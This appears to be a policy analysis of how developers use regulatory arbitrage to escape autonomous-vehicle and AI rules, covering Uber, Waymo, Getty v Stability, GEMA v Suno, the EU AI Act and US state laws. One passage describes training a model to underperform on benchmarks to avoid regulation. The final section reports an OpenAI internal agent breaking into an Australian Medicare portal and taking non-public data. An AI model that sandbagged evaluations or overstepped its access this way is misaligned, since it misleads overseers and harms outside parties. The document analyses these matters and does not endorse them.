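In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber argued that its cars did not meet the state's definition of autonomous vehicles because a safety driver was always present (Fortune, 2016). California's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars on 21 December. The next day Uber sent its cars to Arizona by truck. Somerville and Sage (2016) report in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* that Arizona required no special permit, only the registration that any car needs.

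Governor Doug Ducey was promoting Arizona on social media before Uber announced it would move its self-driving cars there, according to Galvan (2016) in *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*. Ducey said that Arizona welcomed the cars "with open arms and wide open roads", according to IBTimes UK, and contrasted this with California's "more bureaucracy and more regulation". The move therefore involved both regulatory arbitrage by Uber and regulatory competition by Arizona's government.

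Uber already had work under way in Arizona, and Fortune thought it unclear whether the company was reacting to California or following an existing plan. The timing suggests that the rule mattered, since the cars left a day after losing their registrations. The permit cost only $150, and about 20 companies already held one. The larger burden was probably the reporting, because permit holders had to disclose crashes and publish how often a human had taken over from the software. In March 2017 Uber accepted the permit and brought a few cars back to San Francisco, while it continued testing in Arizona.

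On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, attributed the crash mainly to the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended Uber's tests within days, and in May the company closed its Arizona operation.

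The evidence doesn't show that California's permit would have prevented the death in Tempe. The permit required a safety driver, and the car had one. CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016) mentions that Uber planned to put two people in the front seats in San Francisco. By 2018 Uber had cut this to one person per car, which California would also have allowed. A more defensible criticism is that nobody in Arizona's government was checking how Uber supervised its drivers.

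Herzberg's death also occurred in Arizona, the state that had chosen the lenient rule, so the harm did not spill over into another state. Arizona's voters could blame their own governor for it.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, behaved very differently in November 2026. California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several had driven into construction zones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the state's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. It could have continued those rides because the order applied only in California, but it stopped them too.

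Waymo said it took its cars off U.S. highways to evaluate how they were performing, Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. Rides on city streets continued.

Waymo and Uber acted differently partly because their businesses differed. Uber was running tests, and what its engineers learned in Phoenix was useful anywhere. Waymo was selling rides, and it could not serve passengers in Los Angeles by moving its cars to Phoenix. This difference does not explain why Waymo also gave up freeway trips that were still legal in Arizona. A likely reason is that a fault found in California may also exist in Waymo's cars elsewhere. If one of its cars had hit a road worker near Phoenix a week after the ban, Waymo would have had trouble arguing that it did not know about the danger.

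The pause is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it may appear, because Waymo can end it outside California whenever it likes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) links the decision to the regulators' intervention after repeated incidents. Safety problems had already led Waymo to halt freeway rides in California once before in 2026.

### Choosing where to train

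Training a model is easier to relocate than a taxi service because engineers can run the training over the internet on computers in another country, then offer the finished model at home. Courts have considered this mostly in copyright cases, because training usually involves copying large numbers of texts, pictures or recordings, and a country's copyright law normally covers only copies made on its territory.

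The rules on that copying differ a lot.

| Place | May a company copy protected works to train a commercial model? |
|---|---|
| Japan | Yes, since 2019, if the purpose is not to enjoy the works and the copying does not unreasonably harm their owners |
| Singapore | Yes, since 2021, if the company has lawful access to the works; a contract cannot take this right away |
| European Union | Yes, unless the owner has opted out |
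| United States | Sometimes; courts decide case by case whether it is "fair use" |
| United Kingdom | Generally not without a licence; the exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research |

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, an English company, alleging that it had taken millions of Getty's pictures from the web to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) records that Getty dropped the training claim shortly before closing submissions because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Stability had always maintained that the training ran on Amazon computers abroad. Because the claim had been dropped, the judge made no finding on where the training happened.

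Getty also relied on a rule against importing infringing copies, which could have covered a model trained abroad. If someone makes an article abroad and brings it to Britain, the law treats it as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that this applied to the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, which British users could download. The judge accepted that something intangible can be an "article" for this purpose. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they did not contain copies of the pictures, and Getty did not argue that they did.

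University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) takes the outcome to mean that companies can avoid Britain's copyright law by training elsewhere. That seems right for now about the training itself, though no British court has decided whether training a model on protected works without a licence is unlawful. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty asked the Court of Appeal in 2026 to find Stability liable. If Getty wins on the import rule, a model trained abroad and downloaded in Britain would face much the same law as one trained there.

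Stability benefited from training abroad, but there is little sign that it chose the location for legal reasons. Academic researchers in Germany had developed the method behind Stable Diffusion, and Stability gave two of them access over the internet to computers it rented from Amazon. Stability says it wanted to support academic and other non-profit research. A company with that aim would probably have rented whatever computers were available, wherever they were.

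The location of the training also did not protect Stability from every claim. Getty kept its trade mark claim, which concerned images with Getty's watermark that users in Britain could generate, and won a small part of it.

In Germany, the American music generator Suno had less success arguing that it had trained abroad. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers, in a case over well-known songs such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno accepted that it had taken the works from YouTube for training. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) describes the judgment as the first in Europe to impose liability for training that took place entirely outside the EU. The court also ordered Suno to stop copying the works in the United States to train its models. The judgment is not final.

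Bristows, a law firm, advises AI companies that, on this reasoning, training offshore will not protect them against a German collecting society. This is true of Suno, but the court applied American law, not German law, to its copying in America. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that GEMA brought its claim about training under American law, and its claims about the model and its output under German law. The court therefore assessed American fair use itself and decided that Suno's copying did not qualify.

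If a company trained a music model in Tokyo and sold it in Munich, the Munich court, following the same approach, would judge the training under Japanese law, which might well allow it. German law would still apply to the model and its output in Germany. The court found that Suno's model had memorised the songs, because short and simple prompts were enough to reconstruct much of them, and that storing such a model on German servers was an infringement. Training in Tokyo would therefore mainly help companies whose models don't reproduce the songs. The court also based its power to judge foreign training on a special rule for collecting societies, so a record label might not be able to bring the same claim.

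The EU has tried to remove the advantage by regulating sales as well. Its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including owners' opt-outs. Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says this applies wherever the model was trained, so that nobody gains a competitive advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards abroad. A recital is not binding on its own, and requiring a policy is weaker than requiring a licence. But a company that trains in Japan and ignores European opt-outs can expect questions when it sells the model in Europe.

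Japan's exception has been in force since 2019 and Singapore's since 2021, yet there seems to be no well-documented case of a major developer moving its training to either country because of copyright. American developers may see little need, since they can argue fair use at home. A developer could also move its training without announcing it, and outsiders may struggle to prove where a model was trained, as Getty found.

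### Holding products back from the EU

Several developers have launched products late in the EU or left features out there.

- OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy at the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop using Italians' personal data. It restored the service four weeks later with more privacy information and an age check.
- Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023. It launched there in July, after answering questions from the Irish data protection regulator.
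- Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same Irish regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. A reduced version arrived in March 2025.
- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would keep its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU for the time being, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features arrived in spring 2025.

None of these companies left the EU. They gave up some business there for weeks or months and then resumed it, often with changes. Giving up sales in a strict country, even temporarily, isn't arbitrage.

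In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next Llama models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The licence for Llama 3.2 then withheld those models from individuals and companies based there, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with them. An American firm could therefore sell an app containing one of the models in Germany. Meta would reach some European users indirectly, while the firm would have to deal with European rules.

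It is hard to tell how much of each delay the law caused, because companies have a reason to blame regulation when a product isn't ready. Apple Intelligence worked only in American English at first, so a later European launch was likely anyway. But Apple let people in the EU use it on Macs, which its obligations under the Digital Markets Act did not cover. If language had been the only obstacle, Apple would have had no reason to treat iPhones differently.

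The laws involved mostly covered personal data and competition. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025, after all of these delays had started, although Meta may have been anticipating those duties. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how developers respond to safety rules.

### Threatening to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. It opened an office in Dublin, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

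Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that companies and governments use competition between nations as a reason to dismantle safety rules, citing the Reuters report of Altman's remark. The remark fits that argument loosely, because Altman was talking about whether OpenAI could meet the requirements, not about losing a race to China. Abiri also quotes a better example, OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, in which the company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

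In copyright disputes, a warning that developers will train their models elsewhere is more believable than a threat to leave the country. In 2025 the British government consulted on a new copyright exception for AI training that would let owners opt out. OpenAI argued for a broad exception without the opt-out. It has kept its London office and didn't need to threaten to leave, since a developer can stay in London and train its models abroad, as Stability did.

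California's lawmakers heard similar warnings in 2024 over SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and made them liable for certain catastrophic harms. OpenAI wrote in August that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered companies that did business in California wherever they were based. That is a strong reply to a threat to move headquarters, but it does not fully address the worry that engineers might follow investment elsewhere even if the law still applied to their employer.

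Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can know which developers would have left California because of it. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in California. A fairly light law did not drive them out, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter one.

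A threat can also work even if the company never leaves, as HSBC's may have done in Britain.

### Where developers build data centres

Developers have announced very large data centres abroad, some of them in countries with few rules on AI. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi on a campus planned to reach five gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates could offer abundant energy, land and capital from state-backed funds. The chips came from American companies and needed export licences from the US government, which attached security conditions, so the developers accepted an additional set of rules by building there.

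These are mainly the reasons that the companies and governments gave, and a company that wanted lax safety rules would be unlikely to say so. Places with both cheap power and strict law are more informative. In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre near Narvik in Norway, which has plentiful hydropower. Norway is not an EU member, but it applies much of EU law, including the General Data Protection Regulation. A developer looking mainly for lenient rules would be unlikely to choose it. Abiri goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets, not away from them. The data centres do not establish that, because a company that builds in Norway for the electricity may just be putting up with the law.

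Some governments compete on legal terms. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law under which some data centres on its soil could operate under a foreign country's law. The draft appears intended to reassure foreign governments and customers about who controls their data, which is nearly the opposite of offering them an escape from regulation at home.

Local rules on power plants can matter more to a data centre than rules on AI. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines for months without air-pollution permits, arguing that temporary turbines were exempt. Like Uber with its argument about safety drivers, xAI relied on a legal category and did not have to move.

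The clearest case of developers choosing a location for legal reasons involves Chinese companies. American export controls kept Nvidia's best chips out of China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them in other countries. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in Southeast Asian data centres to get access to the chips. The companies could then use the finished models in China. They trained abroad for both the chips and the lenient rules, because the export controls determined where they could use the chips.

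### How many cases meet the four conditions

The table checks the main cases against the four conditions under which arbitrage pays.

| Case | Did the rules differ? | Could the firm change which rule applied? | Did the benefit survive? | Did the gain exceed the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's road tests | Yes | Yes, by testing in Arizona | Yes, its engineers could use the results anywhere | Uber presumably expected so; doubtful after the crash |
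| Waymo's freeway rides | Yes | Not for passengers in California | No | No |
| Stability's training | Yes | Yes, by using computers abroad | Yes in Britain, unless the appeal changes this | Probably |
| Products withheld from the EU | Yes | Mostly not; the firms gave up the market for a time | No | Not as arbitrage |
| Gulf data centres | Yes, on AI | For some local rules | Unclear | No sign that lenient AI rules drove the choice |
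| Chinese firms' training in Southeast Asia | Yes | Yes, by renting chips abroad | Yes, they could use the models in China | Presumably, since they paid for it |

Uber's tests and the Chinese developers' training both look deliberate and meet all four conditions, at least judging by what the companies could expect at the time. Stability's training may be a third case, but only in its effect, since nothing suggests that the company went abroad to avoid British copyright law. OpenAI's threats to leave are not in the table because it did not carry them out.

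Of these cases, only Uber's involved a developer moving to avoid a rule meant to protect the public from an AI system. Other such moves may have gone unreported, because a developer that trains abroad for legal reasons doesn't need to announce it, while one that threatens to leave must tell lawmakers for the threat to work.

In all three cases where the benefit lasted, the rule applied to a stage of development, such as a road test or a training run, and the company could use the result elsewhere. Waymo's passengers and the EU's iPhone owners did not move, so Waymo and Apple had to satisfy the local regulator or give up those customers.

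## Which AI safety rules a developer can avoid by moving

To escape an AI safety law, a developer has to change the law's connecting factor, the fact that decides which jurisdiction's law applies. Some connecting factors are harder to change than others. Uber escaped California's permit rule by moving its road tests out of the state, but Waymo could not avoid the state's rules this way because its passengers were in California.

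### Five connecting factors

Some laws apply to firms established in a country. To escape one, a firm has to move its legal seat, which may take only paperwork, or its real headquarters, which means persuading managers and researchers to move too.

A developer can avoid a law that applies to training done in a particular country by renting computers abroad, without moving its engineers. It may pay more and may have to wait for enough chips. A developer that owns a data centre in that country loses more, though it can still use the building for other work.

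A law on releasing models applies to any model that a firm sells or offers in the country. A firm can't avoid it by moving its offices or computers, because its customers are still there. It would have to stop serving them and give up the profit.

A law that covers AI output used in a country goes further than one that covers only software sold there. A German law on output would cover a Canadian company that ranks job applicants for a German employer and sends back only the ranking, even if the company has never sold its software in Germany. To avoid the law, the company would have to turn down German clients and find out where its other clients use the results.

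Finally, a law can apply to whoever supplies the computing power. A developer that moves still needs the supplier. American export controls on Nvidia's chips work this way, although Chinese developers found a gap by renting the chips in Southeast Asia. Smuggling the chips also gets around the controls, but that is evasion rather than arbitrage. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed.

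### Two calculations

A developer profits from moving only if s × G > M + L. Here G is the gain if the lenient rule applied everywhere, s is the share of that gain the developer keeps, M is the cost of moving, and L is the business lost in strict markets. The figures that follow are invented.

Suppose a developer with offices and computers in France spends $50 million a year complying with an EU safety rule. In the first case, the rule applies to every model sold in the EU. The developer could move everything to Singapore, at a cost equivalent to $20 million a year, and keep selling in Europe. G is $50 million, but s is 0 because the rule would still apply to its European sales. Moving would therefore add $20 million a year to the developer's costs without reducing what it spends on compliance.

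The developer could save the $50 million by leaving the European market. If its profit there is $600 million a year before compliance costs, it would give up 12 times what it saved. Leaving makes sense only if that profit is below $50 million, so a strict rule on sales is more likely to drive developers out of a small country than out of the EU.

Now suppose the rule costs the same but applies only to models trained in the EU. The developer keeps its staff in France and rents computers in Singapore for an extra $8 million a year. One European customer dislikes the arrangement and leaves, which costs another $2 million. No other country has a similar rule, so s is 1. Moving the training saves the developer $50 million and costs it $10 million.

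The developer saves less by moving if the countries where it sells require the same tests before release. If those tests account for 90% of the potential saving, s falls to 0.1 and the move saves only $5 million, less than it costs. With these figures, the developer moves only if s is above 0.2.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17% to development costs. An extra €400,000 is too little to make a large developer move. A 17% increase in the cost of a frontier model might be enough, and so might a rule that delays a release for months while competitors sell their models.

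### The EU AI Act

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on where a model or system is released or used. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. For AI systems, meaning the products built on models, it also covers users established in the EU, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used there. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing these territorial rules; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text.

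According to Recital 22, the output rule is meant to prevent circumvention, for example by a European company that contracts work out to a firm abroad, which does it with a high-risk AI system. The recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article requires only that the output is used there. The difference would matter to a Canadian consultant who uses AI to write a report for a client in Toronto, if the client forwards it to Paris without asking.

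The output rule does not cover general-purpose models themselves. A developer could try to use this gap by keeping its model off the EU market while letting other firms build European products with it, as Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 allowed. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a firm that builds such a product can count as the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU. That firm then takes on the provider's duties, though it may know much less about the model than the developer does.

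The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. If a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk. Its provider must also notify the Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

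The Act doesn't cover research and development before release, except tests in real-world conditions. A developer therefore gains nothing under the Act's safety rules by moving training out of Europe. The duties on general-purpose models apply only if it offers the model in the EU, and they then apply whether it trained the model in Paris or Texas.

The separate duties for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

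### California, New York and China

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) contains no territorial limit. Read literally, it would cover a Texan company that trained in Texas and had no customers in California.

A court might not let California apply its statute beyond its borders, because the "dormant Commerce Clause", a doctrine of American constitutional law, limits states' power to regulate business elsewhere. A developer that cut every tie with California would probably have a good defence, but it would lose access to a large market and a large share of the world's AI researchers. The statute would still cover a developer that moved only its headquarters.

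New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same duties and a narrower scope. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law from a Commerce Clause challenge. The limit also lets developers avoid the law, but only if they keep development, deployment and operation all outside New York. A company that trains a model in Oregon and runs it on servers in Virginia is still covered if it offers the model to New Yorkers.

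The final amendments to the RAISE Act were signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *The RAISE Act*), and the Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. If so, a developer gains little by moving between these places.

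China's main rule on releasing models, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, has applied since August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. Much of what the measures require concerns political content, so they are only partly a safety rule. They exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A developer in Hangzhou can therefore avoid them without moving if it serves only foreign customers, but it gives up its home market.

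### The White House Accord and the bills before Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These duties apply to a company because it signed, not because of where it is based. A developer can therefore avoid them without moving by declining to sign, though it loses reputation and goodwill with the government.

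Two weeks before the Accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders about earlier voluntary commitments, objecting that such promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". California's SB 53 can make a promise somewhat firmer. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework, so any commitment it includes there becomes enforceable. This also gives the developer a reason to include as little as possible.

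Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals before Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing.

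The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. It would also let the government require "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and human oversight of AI research. To escape rules like these, a developer would presumably have to move both its research and its sales out of the United States, and it would still need American chips. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, so a determined company would have time to prepare.

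The table lists what a developer would have to give up under each rule. The entries for the bills are provisional because Congress could still change the bills' scope.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it applies to | What a developer must give up to escape | Does it cover models kept for internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Models placed on the EU market | EU sales | Partly, if the developer uses them in the EU |
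| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 for listed fields | Systems supplied or used in the EU, or whose output is used there | EU sales and clients who use the output in the EU | Yes, for high-risk uses in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Anyone who trains a frontier model | Probably every tie with California | Yes, through confidential summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York | All three activities in New York | Yes, if developed or operating there |
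| China's Interim Measures | In force | Services to the public in mainland China | The Chinese public as customers | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed | Nothing, in law | Depends on standards due in January 2027 |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release of advanced models | Presumably American sales | Apparently not before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Advanced models, through independent evaluations | Presumably American sales | Unclear |
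| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Internal and external deployment | Presumably American research and sales | Yes |

None of these rules depends only on where a developer trains its model, so the second calculation, in which moving saved $40 million, describes a law these governments have not passed so far.

### Avoiding the rules without moving

A developer may be able to avoid AI safety rules without moving. Yew and colleagues describe three tiers of "avoision" of the EU AI Act, meaning conduct that follows the letter of the law but works against its purpose. They found little documented avoision as of 2025, so most of their examples are predictions supported by precedents from other fields.

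In the first tier, a firm tries to stay outside the Act's scope. It might run its system abroad and give the output to a person there, whose decision then affects someone in Europe. The firm could argue that only a human decision had entered the EU. Or it might use AI models outside Europe to tag the speech and images in a video, have ordinary software merge the tags into one label, and send European users only that label. Recital 22 weakens the argument for both arrangements, but no court has ruled on either. Google made a similar argument in the United States, claiming that an Illinois privacy law did not cover the processing of photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because users had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

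The second tier uses exemptions. The Act does not apply to AI developed solely for scientific research, so a company might label commercial work as research and later use the data or the model in a product. The Act also treats open-source AI more leniently, so a company could publish a model under an open licence but withhold the documentation, or publish one that few others can afford to run. The open-source route is of limited use to the largest developers, because its exemptions do not cover high-risk systems or models with systemic risk.

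In the third tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies and aims for a lighter category. It might market a tool for schools as a general-purpose model, since education is a high-risk field. To avoid the systemic-risk label, it might choose benchmarks on which its model does badly, or train the model to do badly on them. Or it could stay below the computing threshold by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one. MultiState reports that New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out.

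These methods need lawyers and engineers but no new premises, so M can be very small, and avoision may be worthwhile where moving would not. The main drawback is that a court may reject the firm's reading of the law.

### Choosing a sandbox

Companies can also look for a friendly regulator within the EU. The AI Act requires member states to provide regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before release. These sandboxes are mainly for high-risk systems. Ahern (2025) warns in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that national authorities may interpret the Act differently, which could lead companies to "play sandbox arbitrage".

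A company that isn't sure whether its hiring software counts as high-risk could apply to the regulatory sandbox in the country whose authority interprets that term most narrowly. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it is protected from fines under the EU AI Act while it is in the sandbox, and it leaves with a report that regulators elsewhere should take into account.

Choosing a member state for its sandbox brings a company limited benefit. Ahern points out that a sandbox cannot relax the law, unlike some earlier sandboxes for financial technology, and that taking part does not create a presumption that the system complies. A company that finds a sympathetic authority gets favourable advice, but a stricter authority in another member state may later decline to follow it. Some companies may avoid sandboxes altogether for fear of revealing secrets.

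The July 2026 amendments also give companies a route that bypasses national authorities. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may now run a sandbox for the whole EU (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act*). Smaller firms get privileged access to sandboxes. To qualify for it, a firm must have fewer than 750 employees and fall under a cap on turnover or assets, which rules out the leading AI developers (Steptoe, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*).

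### Keeping a model for internal use

A developer can avoid a rule on release by not releasing the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their motive is safety, but the models would still fall outside release rules. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

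Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, give reasons to agree with Anthropic. Companies often use internal versions of their models that comply with any request, and may let these versions change the company's code or start training runs. No outside customer gets these powers.

Keeping a model in-house also costs less than leaving a market. The developer loses the income from selling access, but it can still sell a drug the model discovered or a smaller model it helped build. This option becomes more valuable as AI does more of a company's research.

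Whether the AI Act covers such a model is uncertain. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into such a system. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models in internal operation. But the use must be in the EU, so an American developer might avoid the Act by not letting its staff in the EU use the model. The same recital excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers its research, though the argument looks weak if the model writes the code for the next commercial product.

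Even if the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, European regulators would learn little about it. The EU's code of practice requires a detailed report only when a provider places a model on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly get reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures.

California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using their models internally, and to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments every three months. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator must agree to it. Both states' laws also require a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the business, but neither law defines the word.

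Kwon and Casper also doubt that quarterly summaries can keep up with changes to AI systems. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company has had nothing to disclose if it classed each change as minor. The states receive the summaries without the underlying test data and cannot check them independently.

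The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal deployment, which the ARI letter had asked for, would address part of this problem. The tests would still need a clear definition of when deployment begins, because a model can go from experiment to daily use without anyone deciding to deploy it.

### Legal reach and enforcement

A law can apply to a foreign company even when regulators cannot punish that company. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, €30.5 million for collecting photographs of people's faces. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the Netherlands or the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments, so a company with no European assets can ignore a European fine for a long time.

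Unlike Clearview, most large AI developers want European customers, which gives European regulators leverage over them. OpenAI complied with the Italian regulator's order in 2023 although it had no office in the EU. The AI Act adds some leverage by requiring foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and by letting the Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. This leverage is weaker against a small foreign developer that gives its model away, because withdrawing the model does not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

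Developers also can't choose a lenient national regulator for their general-purpose models by opening an office in its country, because the European Commission supervises these models itself. The July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

American states have jurisdiction over companies based there, but the penalties are low. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. New York allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement. A company that finds these laws burdensome has little reason to move, since breaking them would cost less than moving, at least in fines.

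A power to block releases would be harder for developers to ignore, provided the regulator has the capacity to test their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal check, which would bind developers only as far as the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, allowed. With roughly five frontier developers to assess, the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If the center had too few testers, it would have to delay releases or approve models it had barely examined, and only the delays would give a developer a reason to leave.

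## Whether moving, or threatening to move, weakens safety rules elsewhere

When a developer escapes a safety rule by moving, people elsewhere may suffer harm that the new location's weaker rules allowed, or their own government may relax its rules to keep other developers from leaving. The argument that seeking out lenient rules threatens the coherence of AI regulation has five premises.

1. Rules differ between jurisdictions, which is plainly true of both inventorship and AI safety.
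2. Developers can choose among the rules, which is mostly true of rules on where they train or test and mostly false of rules on what they sell.
3. Lenient choices pay, as Uber presumably expected of its road tests in Arizona, though Thaler's South African patent is worth very little.
4. The resulting harm spills over borders.
5. Strict jurisdictions respond by loosening their own rules.

Only one of the last two premises has to hold for the argument to work. If harm crosses borders, one lenient country can leave people elsewhere exposed even if no other government changes its law. If strict countries loosen their rules, their own residents lose protection even if no harm arrives from abroad. A threat to leave may be enough to make a country loosen its rules.

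### Harm that crosses borders

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before breaking into the portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

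OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

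An AI agent in one country can attack a server in any other. A lenient patent ruling can't cause this kind of cross-border harm, because a patent applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it.

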